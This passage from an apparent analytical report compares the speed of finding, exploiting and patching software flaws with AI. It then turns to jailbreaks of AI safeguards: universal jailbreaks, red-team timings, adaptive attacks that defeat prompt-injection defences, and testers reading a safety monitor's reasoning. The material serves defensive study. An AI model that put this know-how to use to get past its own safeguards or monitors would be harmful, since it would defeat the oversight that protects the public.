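DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, an assessment of a bug report, or a bundle of these. All seven teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. A single team would pay less per flaw, since several teams worked on the same flaws. The true cost of finding and patching one flaw is probably between $152 and $8,300.

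The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and 6 in C. They produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws, though they had patched planted flaws about equally well in both languages. If they had had the same 80 per cent chance of patching each real C flaw as they had with planted ones, the chance of failing on all six would have been about 1 in 16,000. The real C flaws therefore seem to have been harder to patch than the planted ones, or different in some way that mattered.

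DARPA announced these results while the teams were still reporting the real flaws to maintainers, so the maintainers had not yet judged all 11 patches. Their review matters because a patch can pass every test and still be incomplete. For example, an AI system might repair the invented file server by checking the length of file names only when somebody uploads a file. The test, which uploads a file with a very long name, would no longer crash the program. But a user could still give a file a long name by renaming it, so the flaw would remain, and attackers could learn from the patch what to look for.

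Somebody therefore has to review each patch, and this reduces the time saved. Suppose that a programmer needs 10 hours to write a patch, and an AI system produces one in 45 minutes that is correct 80 per cent of the time. If a review takes 3 hours and the programmer has to start again after every wrong patch, the average time is

0.75 + 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.75 hours.

The system writes 13 times as fast as the programmer, but the whole job takes a little over half as long as before.

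More recent tools work on a larger scale. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Security, which scans a company's code and proposes fixes. Within three weeks of its launch, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with the model behind it. Anthropic does not say how many of these patches were incomplete, so the figure shows that companies will use AI-written patches but not how good the patches are.

### The queue for fixes

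Open-source maintainers have been much slower to fix the flaws that Anthropic reported. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded Anthropic's figures for 22 May 2026, and Anthropic has since updated them:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
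| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of flaws with a patch doubled, the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about 3. Over the three weeks Anthropic described, Claude Security users patched about 100 flaws a day. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

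In May, Anthropic said that the share was low partly because most of the reports were still within the 90-day period. By November, that reason no longer applied to the 1,596 flaws it had reported by 22 May, which were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for these flaws, about 60 per cent of the flaws remained open. The share still open could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic later removed many duplicates from its totals, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

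Some of the reports also don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers, without review by an outside firm, and warns that these may include false positives. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, checked five findings from Mythos Preview. One was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false. If only one in five of the direct reports were real, maintainers would have patched about 25 per cent of the real flaws instead of 12 per cent, still leaving most of them unpatched.

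The number of patches is also uncertain. About five months into the project, Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed list marked only 202 as fixed. Anthropic may also have missed some patches, because some maintainers don't announce them.

Maintainers seem to deal with the worst flaws first. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14 per cent), compared with about 2 per cent of the rest. Anthropic says a severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Like Verizon's median for complete repairs, this average presumably covers only patched flaws, so the typical wait is probably much longer.

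Checking is slow even before a report reaches the maintainers. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws from Claude models, and Anthropic calls human review the step that limits how fast it can report flaws. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches. They were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports from other people.

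How long a maintainer needs to handle a report depends heavily on what the reporter sends. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes a more welcome approach. A security engineer used AI to search PHP projects for flaws, then concentrated on producing reproducers, which let a maintainer see the problem happen. All the maintainers who contacted the engineer offered to check the findings themselves, and only one interaction was negative. A reproducer probably saves a maintainer more time than a faster search would, because it shortens the checking stage, where reports queue up.

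Deciding how to fix a flaw, like reviewing the patch, can still cause delays when programming is faster. PHP's maintainers had known for two years about the weakness behind PHP2Shell. At first they didn't think it was urgent, then they changed their minds several times about how to fix it without breaking third-party extensions. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. An AI system that writes a patch in 45 minutes would not have settled which extensions it was acceptable to break. Once researchers had shown that the flaws were exploitable, the patches took about two months.

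Maintainers may also choose to wait. On 23 October PHP disclosed another flaw that attackers could exploit only under unusual conditions. In its *News Archive* (2026), the PHP team suggested changing a setting to block such attacks and left the patch for the next regular release, which came out 27 days later. Users could protect themselves on the first day, though the repair would look slow from the dates alone.

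### Before and after AI

The evidence is strongest that AI speeds up finding flaws and that there is a queue of unpatched flaws. The evidence that AI speeds up exploiting flaws is weaker. The table leaves out the time users take to install patches.

| Stage | Before | Now | Who gains | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Several Glasswing partners' earlier rate | More than ten times that rate | Defenders before release; either side afterwards | Good that it is faster, since outside firms checked a sample; the tenfold figure is the partners' own |
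| Keeping a flaw secret | 6.9 years on average in RAND's collection | Eleven reports in six weeks in one case; a five-day embargo broken within hours in another | Whoever acts first once several people know | Weak: a few striking cases |
| Turning a patch into an exploit | Days | 30 minutes | Attackers | Weak to moderate: one expert's test, supported by AISI's results |
| First attack after a patch | 63 days on average in 2018–19 | 7 days before the patch in 2025 | Attackers | Good for the fall since 2018; weak for AI as its cause |
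| Writing a patch | 6 to 40 hours of work | 45 minutes | Defenders | Moderate: a controlled competition, but mostly with planted flaws |
| Reviewing and releasing a patch | No comparable figure | Two weeks on average for severe flaws that got a patch; most reported flaws still have none | Attackers, while flaws wait | Good for the queue, though Anthropic's counts disagree in places |

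## Getting fixes installed and giving defenders a head start

An AI system can write a patch in 45 minutes, but the patch protects a machine only after somebody installs it, which can take months. Defenders who can't install patches faster may still benefit from a head start, a period in which they have a capability or information that attackers lack. They can also set up their systems so that security depends less on speed.

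### Why installation is slow

Before installing a patch, an organisation has to find which of its machines run the faulty program, check that the patch doesn't break anything else, and get approval for the change. It then usually has to restart each machine. In the file-server example, the 290 machines that waited for monthly maintenance might run a payroll system or a production line, which the company rarely stops. The backup server waited longest because everyone had forgotten it.

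Some machines can't get a patch. For example, a hospital scanner may run on an operating system that its maker no longer updates. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to replace such systems or get support for them again, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says ransomware groups also scan the internet for organisations that have not installed available updates.

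The NCSC also warns of a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers many old flaws in quick succession, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. But one update can fix many flaws. Chrome 152, an August 2026 version of Google's web browser, contained 327 security fixes (Google, 2026), and each user got all of them with one restart. Such a rush is harder on a company that runs hundreds of programs, each with its own updates to test.

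### What a bad update can do

Testing takes time, but too little of it can cause outages. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows machines a routine configuration update for its software, which watches computers for signs of attack. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* explains that the company had relied on tests from March. The update made the software access memory outside its permitted area, and Windows crashed.

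CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, including some at hospitals and airlines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* puts this at less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many of the affected machines kept restarting and crashing, so they couldn't simply download a corrected version. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), about 99 per cent of its installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says the company built in a check for this kind of memory error and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process.

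Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if the update is faulty. CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million machines. If the company had sent it to 1 per cent of them first and watched those for 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed.

Customers can also protect themselves from faulty updates by waiting, but only if the faults show up on other people's machines soon enough. Suppose one update in 500 causes an outage that costs a company $1 million. Avoiding such outages saves $2,000 per update on average. If the unpatched flaw has a 1-in-10,000 chance each day of leading to a break-in that costs $10 million, each day of waiting costs $1,000 on average. Waiting is then worthwhile only if faults show up within two days. If attackers become ten times as likely to use the flaw, the limit falls to about five hours. For the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to exploit, waiting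 costs very little.

### Automatic updates and shorter release cycles

Chrome has updated itself since 2008. It downloads each update in the background and applies it the next time the user restarts the browser, so nobody has to approve the change or schedule maintenance. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that assessing, fixing, testing and releasing a fix takes one to two days, and that the wait for a restart can add significantly to the risk. Since Chrome 150, the browser has restarted itself on Macs when an update is ready and no windows are open. Google is also working on a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs. Google doesn't say how long users take to restart, so it is hard to judge how much time these changes save.

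Automatic updates spread a faulty release as quickly as a fix, so Google releases Chrome in stages. Chrome 152, for example, was due to reach users over "the coming days/weeks". But Chrome's source code is largely public, and attackers can study a fix there before most users have it. Google withholds its descriptions of the flaws until most users have updated, which makes the attackers' work harder, but they can still read the code.

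Shorter release cycles reduce the time a finished fix waits for the next version. Chrome moved from a four-week cycle to a two-week one on 8 September 2026, as Mason and Ravichandran (2026) announced in *Fresher features, faster fixes*. Firefox had done the same a week earlier, according to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026). If fixes are equally likely to be ready on any day, their average wait falls from 14 days to 7.

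The gain is smaller for urgent fixes, because they don't wait for a new version. Chrome has issued weekly security updates since 2023, so an urgent fix waits 3.5 days on average. In July 2026 Google was testing two security updates a week, which would reduce this to about 1.75 days. A user who leaves the browser open for two weeks delays the fix by far more than that.

Frequent releases also create more support work. Firefox users ask about 30 per cent more support questions in the first ten days after a release. Those ten days take up 36 per cent of a four-week cycle and 71 per cent of a two-week cycle. Mozilla warns its volunteers about burnout, but it expects fewer unscheduled updates in return. Firefox 152 needed up to six. TechSpot reports that Mozilla considers the new cycle an experiment for now.

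Organisations that repackage a browser also have to keep up with its updates. Debian, a version of Linux, distributes its own package of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. On 16 November 2026, when the next version of Chromium had been available for ten days, Debian's public tracker listed 303 open security issues in the package for Debian 13.

Companies that can't test a new browser every two weeks can use Google's Extended Stable channel, which will stay on an eight-week cycle, according to *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026). Google recommends it for highly sensitive environments where somebody has to vet each change, but calls the two-week channel the most secure choice. Both can be good advice, because a hospital, for example, may be at greater risk from a faulty update than from a flaw that attackers haven't yet used.

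### Blocking rules in front of unpatched systems

A company can sometimes block an attack before it patches the flaw. In the file-server example, a firewall could reject any request with a file name longer than 255 characters. That one rule would protect all 1,000 machines, including the forgotten backup server, as long as every request passed through the firewall. Security companies call this virtual patching.

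The main advantage is that nobody has to restart the protected machines. According to Network World, the firewall vendor Palo Alto Networks says its latest system can put such rules in place within hours of a flaw's discovery, before a patch exists. This is the company's own claim, not the result of an independent test.

A rule blocks only the requests it matches. An attacker may evade it by disguising the long file name or sending it from a machine inside the firewall. Some flaws are also hard to describe in a rule, such as mistakes in checking what each user is allowed to do. If a program lets any customer open any other customer's invoice, the attacker's request looks like a normal one. In two months, Palo Alto's AI system found 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects, and many of those in PHP, Python and Java projects were mistakes of this kind.

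A bad rule can block customers as well as attackers, and CrowdStrike's update shows how much harm a fast change to security software can do. Defenders may also be tempted to treat the rule as a permanent solution and leave the flaw unfixed, which an attacker who finds a way around the rule can exploit years later.

### Official deadlines

Governments can order at least their own agencies to patch faster. On 10 June 2026 the US agency CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaces its 2019 and 2021 directives. One reason CISA (2026) gives for the new directive is that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

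Under the directive, an agency's deadline for dealing with a flaw depends on whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets at least three of these criteria, the agency has three days, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026). Earlier deadlines had averaged two to three weeks. For other flaws, agencies have 14 or 60 days or can wait for the next upgrade, according to 陳's *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (2026). Weekends count toward the deadline, but an agency can also meet it by switching the system off or disconnecting it from the internet.

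CISA hopes that agencies will find the time by postponing less important patches. At one large agency it examined, only 1 per cent of flaws needed a fix within three days and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines, so there are no results yet.

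A deadline can come too late to help even if everyone meets it. In the invented file-server example, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 12 April, a week after the first attack. A three-week deadline would have ended on 3 May, after the staff had patched the 290 machines. A three-day deadline would have ended on 15 April and cut those machines' exposure from 15 days to 10. It would not have protected the forgotten backup server, which is why the directive also requires agencies to identify all the machines they manage.

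Patching a machine doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, so for the most urgent flaws agencies must also look for signs of a break-in. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them.

### How long a head start lasts

AI developers can give defenders time by restricting who may use a new model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI restricted some functions instead of the whole model. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

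The head start lasts at most until an open-weight model can do the same work. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer can't withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with older closed models. One test had 70 short tasks, and the other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours.

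| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concludes that leading open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in most of 2025. The 4-to-7-month gap applies to the better of the two models, since DeepSeek's model was further behind in the simulated attack.

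With a lag of 4 to 7 months from April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will make a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. If Mythos Preview was one doubling ahead of AISI's trend, and open-weight models stay on that trend, they would need another 4.7 months to match it. A later test by British and American institutes supports a longer estimate. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, was better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, The Decoder reports.

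Suppose that defenders find a flaw 30 days after they get access, and that half of the unpatched machines install the fix every 43 days. When the head start ends, this share of machines is still unpatched:

| Time to write and release the patch | Head start of 4 months | Head start of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | 7% |
| 90 days | 100% | 23% |

Faster installation can replace a longer head start. If installation were twice as fast, the 29 per cent in the table would fall to 9 per cent. To get the same result at the original speed, defenders would need a head start two and a half months longer.

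For many open-source programs, even seven months is too short. By 2 November 2026, maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported. At the average rate since May, patching the rest would take them nearly four years, if all the reports are valid. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, which then updated itself on users' machines. A head start therefore helps developers most if they can write fixes quickly and deliver them automatically.

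### Objections to restricted access

Some security specialists think defenders have little real head start. The head of Intruder, a company that sells security testing, argues in TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'* that restricting Mythos is not a practical safeguard. His company used generally available models to build a system that found and exploited a new flaw in WordPress plugins without human help. Another researcher had found the same flaw independently. Australia's signals intelligence agency says cheap open-weight models can reproduce many of Mythos's discoveries, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The agency no longer considers it safe to assume that attackers will lag by many months.

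These results show that attackers can already find some flaws with AI, but not that they can find as many flaws, or ones as difficult, as a restricted model can. Reproducing a discovery can also be much easier than making it, because the tester already knows there is something to find. The defenders' head start consists of the extra flaws that a restricted model finds, and for Mozilla these were the great majority.

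Attackers who use different models from defenders may find different flaws. When Palo Alto compared several models on the same code, one found 139 flaws, including 93 that none of the others found. Defenders could fix everything that Mythos Preview finds and still be vulnerable to an attacker using a weaker model. Part of the difference may be chance, since the same model can find different flaws each time it runs. Google therefore runs its models repeatedly and uses both open-weight and proprietary ones.

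Restricted access also favours large organisations. Small customers benefit when a large vendor fixes a widely used product, but a small vendor without access can't search its own product for vulnerabilities in the same way. The roughly 150 organisations that joined Anthropic's programme in June had also lost two months. Volunteer maintainers may benefit more from other help than from access to a model. Google and other donors have given $12.5 million to a project that supports open-source maintainers, and Google helped found Akrites, which collects vulnerability reports in one place to reduce maintainers' workload.

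Wider access makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 0.2 per cent chance per month of leaking the model or its findings, the chance of at least one leak over four months is 33 per cent with 50 organisations and 80 per cent with 200. A leaked list of flaws would do limited harm if defenders had already fixed most of them, but a leaked model could keep finding new ones.

Attackers can also learn what defenders have found from the patches themselves, even if nothing leaks. Users who are slow to install a patch therefore lose the head start on that flaw soon after the patch comes out. Keeping the patch secret would not solve this, because users need it to fix the flaw.

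### Removing whole classes of flaw

Some measures protect a system no matter how fast attackers work. If the hypothetical file server were written in a memory-safe language such as Rust, automatic checks would stop the program before an overlong file name could overwrite memory. The programmer's mistake might still let an attacker crash the server, but not take it over.

Rewriting old programs takes years, so Google starts with new code and the parts that have had the most flaws. Most of Chrome is still in C++, a language without these protections. Google is replacing components such as image decoders with Rust versions and adding checks to the remaining C++. One of these checks should neutralise up to 90 per cent of a common type of memory flaw in one part of the browser, but reduce speed somewhat. Google expects diminishing returns from adding such checks within a few years.

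The change is further along in Android, Google's phone operating system. Jeff Vander Stoep of Google reported in *Rust in Android* (2025) that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 per cent. He also found that Google had to withdraw medium and large changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++. Fewer faulty changes should also make users less afraid of installing updates.

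Memory safety doesn't prevent the other 80 per cent. Only 8 per cent of the flaws Palo Alto found were the kind that random-input fuzzers are good at finding. Many of the programs were written in languages that already protect memory, such as Python and Java, so their flaws were mostly logic errors. As programmers move to memory-safe languages, logic errors will make up a growing share of the flaws attackers can use.

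### Exposing fewer systems and separating networks

An attacker on the internet can't send a long file name to a server that accepts connections only from inside the company. If 100 of the 1,000 file servers must be reachable from outside, and 10 are still unpatched, on average only one of those 10 will be directly exposed. The NCSC advises organisations to reduce the number of exposed systems and to patch those that remain exposed first. The equipment that controls outside access needs particular attention because it must itself be reachable from the internet. In the PHP attacks, hackers targeted Check Point's security equipment.

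Separating networks limits the damage after a break-in, much as barriers to migration keep parasites in one population. If a company has 1,000 servers on a single network, an attacker who takes over one unpatched server can try to reach the other 999. If the company divides them into 20 separate networks of 50, the attacker can try to reach only 49 others unless he finds a way into another network. The backup server with all the customers' records could have its own network.

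Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) reports CISA's view that attackers already inside a network often use stolen passwords and badly configured systems rather than another software flaw. CISA therefore didn't set equally urgent patching deadlines for the interior of networks. It recommends separating parts of the network, stricter settings and login methods that resist phishing.

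Restricting outgoing connections can also make an exploit useless. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, by making a vulnerable server fetch their code from another machine. A server barred from connecting to unknown machines couldn't fetch it. According to Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing*, such restrictions blocked every public Log4j exploit, even on unpatched servers.

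AI may make it easier to cross from one network to another. In AISI's simulated company, which has about 20 machines in four networks, GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 of the attack's 32 steps. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long attack. Mythos Preview has completed such attacks, but only where there were no defenders. In a real company, each crossing gives the staff another chance to notice the attacker.

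## Attack and update speed for the safeguards of AI models

Some people try to misuse powerful AI models that are offered to the public, so developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse some requests and often add a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Attackers look for jailbreaks and developers block them, so we can measure how quickly each side acts, as we did with exploits and patches.

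The most serious kind of jailbreak is a universal one, which works on a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the safeguards miss one harmful request in five, and the misses are independent, an attacker has about a 1-in-10-million chance of getting ten requests through in a row. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker may get nearly all of them through.

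### From a jailbreak to its counter

An invented case shows the stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | An attacker finds a jailbreak for a chatbot |
| 4 May | He shares it on a forum |
| 6 May | The developer notices it |
| 9 May | The developer has a classifier that blocks it |
| 10 May | The new classifier starts to screen every user's requests |

Attackers can use this jailbreak for nine days. The developer runs the model on its own machines and people use it over the internet, so one update protects everyone. This almost eliminates installation, the slowest stage in fixing ordinary software. If users had to install the fix themselves, and half of those still without it did so every 43 days, the average user's copy would stay vulnerable for another 62 days.

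Hosting gives the defender two other advantages. Every attack passes through the developer's machines, whereas a software vendor rarely sees attacks on its customers. An update also reveals less than a software patch does, because attackers can't download the old and new classifiers and compare them. They can still learn from which requests the classifier blocks, but developers may suspend accounts that keep trying.

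Noticing a jailbreak is now the slow stage of the defender's response. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private may use it for months, because one that gets past the safeguards may also avoid triggering an alarm. As with exploits, sharing a jailbreak makes the defender more likely to notice it.

The developer of an open-weight model can't update the copies that people have downloaded. Removing the model's safeguards is also cheap, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

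Developers can instead leave harmful material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective in open-weight protein models, but that the effect might not last under further training. Developers therefore have to put this protection in place before release, and updating quickly afterwards doesn't help.

Open-weight models also limit what hosted safeguards can achieve. If open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months in cyber capability, even perfect safeguards on the leading models delay misuse by only about that long. AISI calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", and defenders can use it as a head start.

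### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its December 2025 report compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, in the later one.

If another six months had brought the same improvement, an expert would have needed about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. Two models are weak evidence for that projection. The expert's task also differed between them. A publicly known weakness still worked on the earlier model, so the 10 minutes cover finding and applying it, while the later model required a new jailbreak. Blocking every publicly known jailbreak could alone have produced much of the difference in time.

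Results from 2026 don't continue the trend:

| Model | Type of misuse | AISI's time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model in the 2025 report | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later model in the 2025 report | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round of tests |

The Decoder reports the figure for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI describes the tests of GPT-5.6. These results don't show that safeguards have stopped improving, because developers defend most heavily against biological misuse, and AISI usually finds jailbreaks for other requests much more easily. For GPT-5.6, AISI's testers could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers have neither advantage, so they would probably need longer.

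Safeguards also differ greatly between developers. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the non-profit FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks, all built from publicly known techniques, on each of four models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

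GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 1,500 attacks by FAR.AI, which used known techniques, while AISI's experts, who develop new jailbreaks, could get past the safeguards within hours. FAR.AI's test therefore mostly shows which developers have countered publicly known techniques. If the attempts were independent, even 1,500 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of 1 in 500.

An attacker can also choose the least protected model that is capable enough for his purpose. If one developer takes a day to block a jailbreak and another takes a year, the attacker can use the second developer's model. A fast response therefore protects the public only if the slower developers' models can't do the same harm.

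More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In AISI's data, differences in capability account for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097). In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads AISI's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, attributes robustness to how much developers invest in it. He also says that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve.

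### How quickly developers respond

A case from June 2026 has unusually clear dates, which come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The US government, having learned of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found, restricts foreigners' access |
| 12 June | Anthropic, unable to check users' nationality, suspends the model for everyone |
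| 30 June | The government lifts the restriction |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Getting it into service took at most 19 days, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of that time went into training rather than discussions with the government. The suspension prevented misuse of the model but also blocked all legitimate use.

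By Anthropic's account, the suspension prevented little harm. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the jailbreak, though it says US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

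A developer who treats every jailbreak as an emergency will waste time on harmless ones. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The system grades a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Amazon technique would presumably score 0 for added capability, going by Anthropic's account. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

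AISI often finds jailbreaks, and developers try to block them, before attackers can find them. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* quotes Davies as saying that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. After AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. During several rounds of testing for GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI still expected to find similar ones after the launch.

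This makes it possible to estimate what a faster response is worth. Suppose that an attacker starts looking for a new jailbreak as soon as the developer blocks his last one. If he takes F days to find one and the developer takes D days to notice and block it, he has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

D / (D + F).

An expert who needs seven hours can find a jailbreak in about one working day. The table compares this with a search that takes ten days, and Anthropic's upper limit of 19 days with a response in one day:

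| Attacker's search | Developer's response | Share of time with a working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 19 days | 95% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
| 10 days | 19 days | 66% |
| 10 days | 1 day | 9% |

As in FlipIt, the outcome depends only on the ratio of the time attackers take to find a new jailbreak to the time the developer takes to notice and block it, so improving one may not be enough if the other is poor. The calculation assumes that somebody keeps looking for jailbreaks, which is more likely for a popular model than for an obscure one. It also assumes that each jailbreak takes as long to find as the last, but a developer who blocks a whole family of jailbreaks at once also makes the next one take longer to find.

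### Retraining on a few observed attacks

A large model takes months to train, but a developer can retrain a small classifier much more often, similar to how an immune system adapts within the lifetime of a slowly reproducing host. *Rapid Response* (2024) was an early test of this approach. The developer starts with a few observed jailbreaks, has a language model write many variants of them, and retrains the classifier on the variants so that it learns to recognise the strategy behind a jailbreak and not only its exact wording.

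To test this, the researchers measured how often attacks still succeeded with the observed strategy and with a variant the defence had not seen. They also checked whether the defence now refused harmless requests. They assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbreak's harmful output after the model had produced it, so the experiment measures how well a developer can counter a jailbreak, but not how long it takes to notice one.

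*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) follows the contest for longer. The researchers trained a detector on one month of human-labelled jailbreaks, then tested it on the next nine months. It got worse over time, though its error rates stayed fairly low. Retraining it every week on new human labels would help but take a lot of work, so they retrained it on new examples it had labelled itself. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most of the new ones.

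The fixed detector is one half of a time-shift experiment, with a past defender facing future attackers. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, come close to the other half, with a newer defender facing past attackers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another fixed set, which attacker models wrote specifically to break earlier GPT models, and notes that those earlier models were bound to score lower on it.

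Both sides are therefore adapting, as the bacteria and phages were. AISI's results are a better guide to which side is ahead, because they pair attackers and defenders from the same date. Its experts still get past the safeguards, but for well-defended models they need hours and a new jailbreak.

### When the attacker sees the defence first

Many published defences were never tested against attackers who could study them and adapt. Earlier evaluations mostly used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page. Adaptive attackers defeated all 12. Human testers succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had never worked.

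Later research supports this, although the size of the effect varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences. With one small open-weight model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8 per cent of the time. With another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points, compared with 20.1 for the first. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

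A test against a fixed list of attacks can therefore rank defences in the wrong order. A defence that blocks every attack on the list may block only those attacks, like the Core War programs that beat one opponent and lost to most others.

These experiments may also make attackers look stronger than they are against a hosted model. In them, the attacker can adapt indefinitely while the defence stays the same. A developer who watches the attempts can change the defence during the attack or close the attacker's account. The results apply most directly to defences that nobody updates, especially those of open-weight models.

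*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that tried to make models reveal secrets and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. It eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it stopped all 15,000 attacks against it.

That result is encouraging for passwords, because the program can search for the exact secrets. A harmful answer about biology or hacking can take many forms, so a simple filter for it would be much harder to write. Where such a filter is possible, the defence depends less on speed, as it does in software written in memory-safe languages.

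### Automating both sides

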